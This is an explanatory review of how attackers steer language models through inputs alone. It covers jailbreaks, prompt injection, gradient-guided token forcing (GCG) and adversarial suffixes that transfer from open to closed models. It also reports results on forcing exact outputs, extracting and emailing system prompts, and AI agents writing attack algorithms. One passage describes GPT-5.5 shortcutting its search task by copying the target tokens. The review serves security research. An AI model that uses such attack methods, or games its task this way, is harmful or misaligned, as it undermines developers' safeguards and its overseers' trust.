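# How precisely attackers can control an AI model through its inputs alone

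## What an attacker can reach through prompts alone, and how control is measured

In an inference-only attack, someone tries to control an AI language model using only the text it receives while it runs. The attacker cannot copy the model, look inside it or retrain it, but can type prompts like any other customer, or leave text on a web page, in an email or in a code repository for someone else's AI system to read. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 932 security papers published since 2023 and counted 2,521 distinct attacks of this kind.

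Most prompt-only attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection places instructions in content that someone else's model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker. The categories overlap, since an injected instruction can carry a jailbreak (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*). Jailbreakers usually work in their own session to get forbidden text, while an injection targets another person's session. If the model in that session can send email or run code, the damage comes more from what it does than from what it writes.

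### Weights, context and safeguards

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In the largest systems they take up terabytes. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, three words usually make four tokens. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers.

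The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer another time. The weights don't change between conversations, so the context is the main thing that shifts the probabilities, and anyone who supplies part of the context can influence them.

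A model's context usually mixes text from several sources. A company's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, then the user's messages, then perhaps retrieved documents and the results of tools the model has called. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses in applications built this way to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A sentence in a retrieved PDF consists of the same kind of tokens as an instruction from the user. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

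Safety training changes a model's weights. In the standard sequence, developers first train the model to predict raw internet text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers, and then reward the kind of response people prefer, as judged by human comparisons between answers. This makes refusal the likely response to a dangerous request, but other responses remain possible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) interpret their results as a sign of "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

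Developers place filters around the model. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI systems called classifiers alongside its Claude Fable 5 model to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Developers also restrict access and monitor use after the fact. Combining safeguards like this is called defence-in-depth, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting it across training, deployment and monitoring. An attack that works in a laboratory on an open model without these added safeguards has therefore overcome only the model's trained refusals, and may still fail against a commercial service.

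### Levels of access

Attackers differ most in what they can access. The levels below are ordered from least to most access, each listed with the nearest category in NIST's taxonomy.

| Access | What the attacker does | NIST's category |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Submits text to the model, reads the answers, adjusts | Query access |
| Planting text | Puts text in a page, file or email that another person's model reads | Resource control |
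| Fine-tuning through a company's interface | Uploads training examples; the company trains and hosts the altered copy | Model control |
| Reading the weights | Holds a full copy, openly released or stolen | White-box knowledge |
| Changing the shared model | Alters the weights or training data of the model that others use | Model control or training data control |

This section covers inference-only attackers, who can only send prompts to a model or plant text that ends up in its input. They have at most black-box access, which is limited to the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets someone see or alter the model's internals.

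Attackers who can only send prompts still differ in how much access they have. Some services let customers set how random the sampling is, make particular tokens more or less likely, or see the probabilities behind an answer, and each of these gives a patient attacker more information or control. Someone who plants text on a page for a model to read often gets less feedback than any customer, and may never learn whether a model read it.

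NIST groups fine-tuning interfaces with openly released weights because the attacker changes the model's parameters in both cases. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attackers who read and edit the weights directly from those who upload data and observe what comes back. This distinction is more useful for judging what weight security can stop, because a customer who fine-tunes a model through the company's own interface goes well beyond prompting without stealing its weights.

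The distinction between planting text and tampering with training data is also less sharp than it looks in a table. A malicious file in a public code repository can reach a model when an assistant opens it, or months earlier, when a developer collects the repository as training data. The attacker posts the file in the same way in both cases, but only the first is an inference-only attack.

Many attacks are developed on a surrogate model that the attacker has full access to, then used on a target to which the attacker can only send text. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines access with respect to the target alone. By this definition, an attacker can have complete white-box access to an openly released model but no access to the private system a company built from it, not even the ability to send a test query. That attacker counts as inference-only towards the target. This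 convention is right for questions about theft, because securing the target's weights doesn't take the surrogate away. It stops applying if the surrogate is a stolen copy of the target.

### Five measures of control

"The attack worked" can describe very different achievements, and five measures help to keep them apart.

Specificity is how precisely the attacker can control the outcome. The least specific attacks only keep the model from refusing, while the most specific make it write the exact words the attacker chose.

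Reliability is how consistently an attack works over repeated attempts and different requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a recipe that keeps producing harmful and accurate information through a process of many steps. Repeated trials are needed to show that the recipe works, while a screenshot is enough to prove the single toxic output.

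An attack's reach is whose use of the model it affects, which can be the attacker's own, one victim's, or everyone's. Affecting everyone's use requires the ability to alter the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which foreign operatives poison the training data of a popular coding agent, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies spend nine months installing the flawed software it writes. Reach is different from harm, because a jailbreak confined to one person's session can still hurt others if that person uses the output.

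Persistence is how long an attack keeps working after the attacker stops acting. Text typed into a chat normally stops having an effect when the chat ends. Text that gets into an assistant's stored memory can return in later sessions, and a poisoned document keeps working until someone removes it. Attackers who can change the model's weights face a higher standard for persistence, and they may aim for hidden behaviour that survives further fine-tuning.

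The effort an attack takes includes money, computing time, number of queries and human skill. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks guarded models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Counting attempts alone can badly understate the effort. In the trials by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack submitted a single final response per request for judging, but its settings called for 250 rounds of search with 512 candidate strings in each, or 128,000 in total.

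Developers who triage jailbreaks measure them differently. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in July 2026 with four axes: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. The second axis is close to one part of reliability, and the last two are forms of cost. Specificity, reach and persistence have no axis of their own, which is reasonable for a scale aimed at users who misuse their own sessions. The first axis measures danger, which can change while control stays the same. Anthropic's example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have scored as serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects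 it.

### Specificity in bits

Specificity is the only measure with a natural unit, the bit. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and *n* bits identify one possibility among 2ⁿ.

Take a model that will either refuse a request or comply. An attack that turns the refusal into compliance settles one two-way choice, so about one bit. Forcing a chosen answer to a multiple-choice question with four options settles two. Now suppose the attacker wants ten exact tokens. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, works with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a typical size, and notes that each output token takes log₂ *V* bits to specify, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The sum is then

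10 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 10 × 15.6 ≈ 156 bits.

There are roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and this attacker has picked one.

The bit count doesn't measure difficulty or harm. Anyone can get 156 bits of control by asking a chatbot to repeat a harmless ten-token sentence. Exact control becomes interesting when something should prevent it, such as safety training, a filter, or the fact that the instructions should come from another person. Changing a refusal to compliance takes only one bit, but that change may release instructions for a weapon, and the attacker can then steer the rest of the answer with ordinary prompts, as any user does. The count is useful for showing how little the jailbreak itself had to determine.

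Most of the literature studies this loose kind of control. Iyer and colleagues catalogued 507 attack types, of which 377, about three quarters, aim only to get past safety training.

Control can also be exact without being dependable. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, has terms for this distinction, which Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *GenCtrl*. An outcome is reachable from a given starting context if some sequence of inputs produces it. The model is controllable over a set of outcomes only if every one of them is reachable from every starting context. Cheng and colleagues tested language and image models with ordinary prompts and found that they seldom met this standard, even on simple tasks.

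That result is about prompting in general, and it is less reassuring for defenders than it seems. The method samples prompts from a chosen distribution and ignores outcomes that too few of them produce. With ten possible outcomes, its bound implies that 104 samples are enough to see, with 95% confidence, every outcome that at least one prompt in twenty produces. But an attacker has no reason to sample prompts this way, and such a test would miss the kind of string that a computer search finds only after thousands of tries.

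### Why a high success rate can mean little control

Researchers mostly report reliability as an attack success rate. In a common version, described by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker gets up to *K* responses for each of *n* requests, a judge marks each response as a success or failure, and the rate is the share of requests with at least one success. The rate depends on what counts as success, who judges it, and how large *K* is, and none of these choices is visible in the number itself.

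If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The 60% figure is relevant to an attacker who needs one forbidden answer and can keep asking, while the 1% figure is relevant to an attacker whose planted text gets only one chance at a victim's assistant.

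The choice of judge can affect the score even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translated the answers back. A judge that checked only for stock refusal phrases scored it at 96.0%, the best of the eight. A second judge, a language model told to check whether answers were specific and convincing as well as free of refusal, scored it at 2.7%, the worst. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only turned the request back into English, because the model had treated the request as a translation exercise.

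The 2.7% figure is not verified either, because nobody had labelled the answers by hand and the stricter judge was itself an unvalidated model. A third judge may have undercounted successes. It found none in 150 cases of an attack built on layered fictional stories, where the stricter judge found 56. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that rephrases requests led the story-based attack by 32 percentage points under one set of rules and trailed it by 50 under another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on similar comparisons between unlike measurements.

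So a 96% success rate may count an attack as successful if the model avoided the words "I cannot" on at least one of several tries. That shows less than one bit of control, the choice between refusal and compliance, because a model can avoid those words without complying. An attack that put ten chosen words into another person's output 5% of the time would show much finer control, despite its lower success rate.

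### Reading weights and writing them

Stealing weights is different from tampering with them, although talk of "protecting the weights" often covers both. A thief only reads the weights, obtaining a copy that they can run and alter as they please. Even if they remove the copy's safety training, the original goes on serving its users unchanged. Tampering involves writing to the model that other people use, and the attacker need not take a copy. Banerjee and Aarne describe the distinction in standard information security terms. Theft breaches confidentiality, the secrecy of the weights, and tampering breaches integrity, the assurance that weights, training data and the systems around them remain as their owner intended.

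RAND's study of how to secure model weights, the source of a widely used set of security levels, covers theft, copying and mimicry. It says that integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces also matter, but leaves them out of scope. Its threat model (an account of which attackers a defence has to stop) centres on theft, so it doesn't cover an inference-only attacker, who neither reads nor changes the target's weights.

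How precisely and reliably can people control what a model says and does if they can only send it text or plant text where it will read it? Whose use of the model can they affect, for how long, and at what cost? And how much protection does a threat model still offer if it relies mainly on keeping the weights from being stolen?

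## Forcing exact words and chosen answers

Making a model write an exact sentence, number or web address takes far more control than getting it to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Asking in plain words may not work if the model was trained to answer differently, so researchers choose the words they want and have a computer search for an input that makes the model likely to write them.

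### The token-forcing objective

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote attack software, gives the standard form of the goal. The search tries to find the attack string x with the smallest loss:

L(x) = − Σ log p_θ(tᵢ | C(x) ⊕ t₁…tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, T

- x is the string of tokens the attacker may choose freely.
- t₁ to t_T is the target, the T tokens the attacker wants the model to write.
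- C(x) is the whole context with the attack string in place, including the system prompt, the user's request and the formatting that separates one speaker from another.
- ⊕ joins two pieces of text, so the model has the earlier target tokens in front of it when it reaches token i.
- p_θ is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the next target token.
- The logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The minus sign turns the sum into a positive number that shrinks towards zero as the target becomes certain.

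Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so e^(−L) is the chance of getting the entire target when the software samples at random. For a target of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30, and e^(−2.30) is 0.10, the chance of getting both. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The model then produces the full target as long as each target token is the most likely one at its position, even if the probability of the whole sequence is modest.

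The usual search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), computes the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible swap of a single token would help. It then tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 to 3,000 rounds with 512 candidates in each, or up to about 1.5 million trial strings for one attack. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so anyone running this search needs a full copy of some model.

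An attack is more reliable when it targets exact words than when it describes the desired output loosely. Geiping and colleagues also tried an objective that only made a list of stock refusals unlikely. Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, still refused under that attack, but in mock-Shakespearean English, which scored well on the objective and was useless to the attacker. A fixed target rules out such substitutes for the words it covers, though it doesn't constrain what the model writes afterwards.

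### How many tokens in for each token out

In 2023, Fort measured how much text an attacker could dictate per token of input. The experiments used small open models, mostly from the Pythia research family, with random tokens as both context and target. The attacker replaced tokens at the start of the context in some experiments, and in others altered activations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. People who can only send text can't alter activations, so the comparison shows how much the text interface limits their control.

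For activations the results fitted a straight line:

t_max = κa

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and t_max is the target length at which the attack's success rate drops to 50%. The slope κ (kappa), which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate per controlled token. It was 24.2 on the Pythia model with 70 million parameters (weights) and reached 128 across the Pythia models. It is unclear how exact this control was, because the paper's text defines success as producing the complete target, while its plot labels refer to the fraction of target tokens that came out right. If the labels are right, a 50% success rate means that half the target tokens were correct, which is weaker control than producing the complete target in half of the attempts.

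Replacing text was a far weaker attack. For each position in turn, the search tried all 50,304 vocabulary tokens and kept the one that helped most. Forcing one random token took 11.7 replaced tokens, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. Fort averaged these into a multiplier of 0.12, or about 8 attack tokens for each output token. This average slightly overstates the attacker's control because it seems to give the most weight to the noisiest of the three estimates. Conventional weighting, which favours the most precise estimate, gives about 11 attack tokens for each output token.

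Counted in tokens, then, activations look about 200 times as powerful as text. Counting bits removes nearly all of that gap. One token from this vocabulary carries log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits, and the activations for one token are 512 numbers of 16 bits each. So for the activation attack:

input: 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits

output: 24.2 × 15.6 ≈ 378 bits

ratio: 8,192 ÷ 378 ≈ 21.7 input bits per output bit

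For text, the bits per token cancel, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3. Both results match Fort's published figures. The paper mistakenly gives the number of possible activation settings for a token as 2²⁰⁴⁸. It should be 2⁸¹⁹², because 512 × 16 = 8192. The error doesn't affect the measurements.

Text was therefore about 2.6 times more efficient per bit than activations, but activations give an attacker more control because they contain many more bits. Fort concludes that accepting input only as tokens is a strong defence in itself, because it limits the bits an attacker can control. Fort also warns that some systems skip the tokens and insert encoded images or documents as activations. However, an outsider who supplies an image controls those activations only indirectly, through the image's pixels.

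One simple search on one tiny model needed eight attack tokens for each output token. That ratio could be lower, but it can't fall below one for arbitrary targets. If the rest of the context is fixed and decoding is greedy, each attack string produces exactly one output. There are only as many ten-token strings as ten-token targets, so no shorter string length could cover every target. Predictable text needs fewer attack tokens, because a short request can make the model reproduce a long passage it has memorised. Random tokens allow no such shortcut, which is why researchers like them as a test.

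### Which words a prompt can reach

The effort required also depends on which word the attacker wants. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. They tested three open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

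When the target was the word that came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the true next word is often one the model would have ranked highly anyway. In a harder test, the targets were the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely after each of 25 passages, and the search reached at least 85% of them. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, the success rate on Falcon-7B was 46.43%.

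That last figure is close to Fort's. Ten tokens had slightly less than a 50% chance of forcing one arbitrary token on a model with 7 billion parameters, while Fort needed 11.7 tokens for a 50% chance on a model a hundredth of the size. The search methods differed, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but neither experiment suggests that an attacker can reliably force an arbitrary word with only a few tokens.

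A token's original rank barely predicted how long a prompt it needed, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with prompts of four tokens or fewer. A low starting probability is therefore poor protection against a determined attacker. The search failed for some tokens, but a better search might have found prompts for them. Proving that no prompt exists requires mathematical analysis of the model's internals.

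These results concern a single token, but Geiping and colleagues targeted whole phrases and behaviours, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. They used a cautious system prompt that Meta later withdrew because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

| What the attack string made the model do | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a particular 15-digit number (256 attack tokens) | 100% |
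| Write a set profanity (8 to 16 tokens) | 100% |
| Name a fictional character as US president | 83% |
| Promise a refund that its instructions forbade (64 tokens) | 100% |
| Repeat a confidential system prompt that the search had never used | 90% |
| Repeat the system prompt and email it to the attacker | 55% |
| Keep writing far past the normal end (64 tokens) | Average reply rose from 128 to 6,019 tokens |

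Researchers also built 16-token strings that made the model end its reply immediately, and a string of only Chinese characters that made it output a web address they had chosen.

The percentages measure overlap with the target text, averaged over 50 sampled replies. A score of 100% means that the whole target appeared every time. A score of 83% could mean either that the model produced most of the sentence in every reply or that it produced all of it in most replies. Other models were often harder to control. The profanity attack scored 43% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and a refund attack scored 41% on the 70-billion-parameter version.

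Many of the strings the search found look like broken computer code mixed with words from several languages. Geiping and colleagues think the code fragments make the model switch from conversation to completing a program, where its safety training has less effect. Stray brackets and pieces that resemble the markers between speakers make it harder for the model to distinguish the user's text from its own. These explanations are interpretations made after the strings were found, and the search still worked when the researchers banned letters. It struggled when they allowed only a few dozen symbols, such as invisible characters.

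Exact control could also be brief. After writing the forced profanity, the model sometimes apologised or asked why the user was talking that way. Long targets also needed long attack strings. The 256-token attack used about 17 tokens for each digit it forced. Noisy measurements hinted that the attack string has to grow faster than the target, in which case Fort's linear relationship would underestimate the attack length needed for text. Geiping and colleagues point out that a stronger search could change how the two lengths are related.

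### What better search algorithms achieve

By 2026, AI agents were writing stronger algorithms to search for attack strings. In *Claudini*, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a loop that normally involved no human. It read the code for 33 published attack methods and their scores, wrote a new method, ran it and used the result to plan the next attempt. The agent wrote only the search algorithms, which then produced the attack strings.

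The training task was pure token forcing, in which each algorithm had to use a string of 15 tokens, with no other context, to make the model write ten random tokens. The agent tried roughly 100 versions on three open models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the algorithms on new random targets and on two further models. In these tests, each attack was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a modern data-centre chip can perform in minutes.

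The published results for this task are losses, so they don't show how often the model produced all ten tokens exactly. The losses appear to be averages per token, although the formula is a sum, because even the worst method tested on Llama-2 had a loss of only 14.6. A model that gave equal probability to each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4 per token, or 104 for ten.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the training models, the best of Claude's algorithms reached a loss of 0.27 per token, against 2.24 for the best older method after automated tuning. At a loss of 0.27, the chance of sampling a full ten-token target is e^(−2.7), or about 7%. At 2.24, it is about one in five billion. The typical result was therefore much better than before, but still far from reliably forcing ten random tokens under random sampling. Greedy decoding would do better, and because 0.27 is an average,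 the search may have solved some targets completely. The spread between targets was larger than the average, which suggests that some were easy and a few were hard.

The gains were also uneven across models. On Llama-2-7B, the same algorithm scored 4.49, worse than the 3.05 of a tuned version of GCG. At either score, the full target is practically impossible to sample. On the small Gemma-2-2B, an older method with its default settings did better than the best of Claude's algorithms, scoring 0.27 against 0.67. Averaged over all five models, Claude's best algorithms scored 1.85 and the best tuned older method 2.51.

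Claude mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted their settings, adding few new ideas. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well as Claude in the same loop. An attacker with published code and a capable coding agent could plausibly do the same.

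### Choosing the answer without naming it

Sometimes an attacker only needs the model to choose a particular answer, not to produce exact words. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that would push a model towards a chosen kind of answer without mentioning the task or openly stating the goal. Their search doesn't need the target model's weights, gradients or probabilities. A language model writes 24 candidate prompts about things like lighthouse keepers and sealed ledgers, and a filter removes any that contain forbidden words. The software tests the rest on sample questions, keeps the five that work best and has the language model write 24 variations on them. It repeats this for three rounds.

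The goals were to make the model pick the first option in a multiple-choice question, pick a wrong option, or answer a school maths problem with an even number, a prime number or a number below ten. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of replies that met the goal, first for a plain order, such as an instruction to always choose the first answer, and then for the disguised prompt. Bold marks cells where the plain order did better.

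| Goal and test | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, GPQA | 51.1 / 68.2 | 63.3 / 63.9 | **71.1 / 69.7** | 92.2 / 99.7 |
| First option, OpenBookQA | **83.0 / 82.8** | 35.2 / 81.5 | 24.4 / 73.7 | 89.9 / 99.9 |
| First option, MMLU-Pro | 28.4 / 59.0 | 51.5 / 70.6 | 35.9 / 58.0 | 89.0 / 99.0 |
| Wrong option, GPQA | 75.7 / 81.5 | **81.1 / 79.3** | 79.0 / 79.3 | 71.1 / 72.2 |
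| Wrong option, OpenBookQA | 63.4 / 63.9 | **57.8 / 54.9** | **86.6 / 46.4** | **92.0 / 81.0** |
| Wrong option, MMLU-Pro | 77.8 / 78.2 | **86.3 / 85.7** | 82.9 / 85.0 | 82.9 / 86.5 |
| Even number, GSM8K | 70.8 / 75.2 | 66.5 / 68.6 | **77.9 / 72.6** | **89.5 / 68.9** |
| Prime number, GSM8K | 13.4 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 15.0 | **16.9 / 14.8** | **65.7 / 15.4** |
| Below ten, GSM8K | 21.8 / 28.0 | 22.7 / 30.6 | **40.5 / 35.2** | **78.0 / 18.3** |

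Plain instructions did better in 13 of the 36 comparisons, and by a wide margin on the largest model's number tasks. The first-option results are the most convincing evidence of control. Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option at least 99% of the time on all three tests, which is nearly two bits of control on a four-option question.

The paper's accuracy scores provide a rough baseline for the wrong-answer results. With ordinary prompts, Qwen3.5-27B got 4% to 8% of OpenBookQA questions wrong, so 81% wrong is a drastic change. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, random guessing would give wrong answers 75% of the time, so the same model's 72% could mean that the prompt merely stopped it from thinking properly. Llama-3.2-1B's 54.9% on OpenBookQA is within its ordinary range of error rates.

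The number tasks have no unsteered baseline. The disguised prompts produced primes between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time on all four models, even though the largest model is more than 30 times the size of the smallest. We would expect similar rates if the prompts did nothing and about 15% of answers were prime anyway. Only the plain order on the largest model clearly steered answers towards primes, producing them 65.7% of the time.

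The paper's title implies that the successful prompts were irrelevant, which is also doubtful. Two published examples paraphrase the goal. The one for picking the first option describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and the one for prime numbers asks for a result that nobody can arrange in rows or split into smaller pieces. Batorski and colleagues checked that their prompts had little in common with the tasks, but they compared them with descriptions of the tests, which wouldn't reveal a resemblance to the hidden goal. Their experiment with gibberish adds to the doubt. Prompts made mostly of nonsense characters got Qwen3.5-27B to pick the first option on GPQA only 56.7% of the time, against 99.7% for the readable ones.

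A disguised order can still be useful to an attacker, because a person or keyword filter looking for "choose option A" would find nothing suspicious in a paragraph about breath in a cave. But the experiments put these prompts in the system prompt, which outsiders can rarely write to. Batorski and colleagues leave open whether the prompts would also work as prompt injections.

### Asking for words and forcing them

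In *Claudini*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same assignment as Claude but skipped the search. Within eight attempts it found that the ten target tokens would fit in a 15-token string, so it put them in the starting string. This lowered the loss on Qwen to 0.04, below what any genuine search algorithm achieved. The researchers excluded the result from the main comparison because they could learn nothing about search from it.

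Nothing in the random-token task or in Fort's experiments discouraged the model from producing the target output, so forcing that exact output gives an attacker no power that an ordinary user lacks. Such experiments measure how sensitive a model is to its input and how well a search finds inputs that produce the target.

The refund attack by Geiping and colleagues is closer to a real conflict, because someone other than the attacker had written part of the context and wanted a different outcome. An imaginary car dealer's system prompt told the model never to give refunds, whatever the complaint. The attacker controlled only the customer's message and still got the model to promise a refund. The attacks on confidential system prompts involved the same kind of conflict, since the model had explicit instructions not to reveal them.

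The hardest test of this sort in *Claudini* used Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The model treats the user's request as trusted and the accompanying data as untrusted, and it is trained not to follow instructions in the data. The researchers placed 50 harmless instructions in the trusted part. The attacker could add text only to the untrusted part, including a 20-token string from the search, and had to make the model write "Hacked" instead of the answer.

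The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best tuned older method succeeded on 41 (82%). Unlike the losses, these figures count attacks that produced the chosen word. The word is short, so the result shows highly reliable but only modestly precise control. With only 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model, with a tenth of the computing budget, the best success rate was 92%.

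The version of GPT-5.5's software that started by copying the target had the lowest loss on random tokens, but it did worse than the older tuned method against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the planted text. Against that model, the attacker needed to optimise the input rather than simply copy the target.

The algorithm carried over from the small models to Meta-SecAlign, but each attack still required gradients from Meta-SecAlign itself, and so a full copy of it. If a model is openly released, an attacker can run the search on their own computers and then send the finished string to any company that uses the model unchanged. If a company keeps its model's weights private, attackers can't run that search on it and have to hope that a string built on another model will also work.

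## Attack strings built on open models and used on closed ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues built attack strings on small open models and found that some of the strings also got ChatGPT, Bard and one version of Claude to answer requests they would normally refuse (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). Their attack leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds a 20-token suffix, most of which looks like gibberish.

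### How the search finds a suffix

This paper introduced GCG, the gradient-guided search used in most of the work on forcing models to write exact words. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used it to force only the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the user's request. A model that has written that much usually goes on to comply. The target repeats the request because a suffix aimed at "Sure" alone could produce that word by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

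With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. In each of 500 rounds, Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, then tested 512 random swaps from that shortlist.

A suffix found this way may depend on the wording of one request or on a quirk of one model. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over 25 requests and two or four models, and kept a swap only if it lowered the total. The search began with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The models were two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, also two sizes of Guanaco. All four descend from Meta's first Llama and share a vocabulary, so the software can add their gradients token by token.

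### Results on the source models and on closed ones

Zou and colleagues built a test set with two halves. In one, an attack succeeds only if the model writes a specific harmful sentence exactly. These sentences average 16 tokens. In the other, an attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. Their initial results come from models whose internals the search could fully access.

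| Test on the source model | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | 88% | 57% |
| Compliance, a new suffix for each request | 99% | 56% |
| Compliance, one suffix for the 25 requests used in the search | 100% | 88% |
| Compliance, the same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 84% |

On Llama-2, one shared suffix worked better than suffixes tailored to each request. Training on several requests seems to have led the search to a more reliable suffix, even without transfer to other models.

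The researchers then tried their suffixes on closed models with 388 harmful requests. They tested only compliance there, never exact sentences.

| Percentage of requests the model complied with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
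| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets four tries at each request, or up to 32 for PaLM-2, the Google model then behind Bard. The PaLM-2 limit is higher because the researchers sampled eight answers per suffix and counted any success. Adding Guanaco to the search made the attack much more successful on Claude 1 and slightly less successful on GPT-4. The joined suffix also did worse on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

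Searching for longer did not always help. In the four-model run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the source models kept improving slightly. The later swaps were probably fitting details of Vicuna and Guanaco that the closed models didn't share.

### Exact words do not carry over

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether strings that force a model to output exact sentences also transfer, by building them on one open model and running them unchanged on another. The success rate was zero in all four pairings, including from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to the 13-billion-parameter one. By contrast, Zou and colleagues had found that compliance suffixes built on the smaller Vicuna worked nearly every time on larger Vicuna models.

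The difference makes sense because specifying 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes up to about 240 bits, while specifying compliance takes about one. An attack that needs an exact sentence also fails if a single token is wrong. If each token independently had an 80% chance of staying correct on a new model, all 16 would be correct less than 3% of the time. A suffix that only needs to make compliance likely can succeed with many different wordings of the answer.

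Hayase and colleagues regained exact control by querying the target model during the search. A surrogate model narrowed thousands of candidate strings to a short list, which the target model then scored. The attack made GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closed OpenAI model, produce 86% of 574 harmful sentences exactly, for at most 20 cents each. The search was not responsible for all of this success, because 28% of the sentences came out as soon as the researchers filled the prompt with copies of the target sentence. The attack also needed token probabilities from OpenAI's interface. OpenAI restricted access to them in two steps, and by May 2024 an attacker could still infer them, but at a much higher price.

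### Failures to repeat the result

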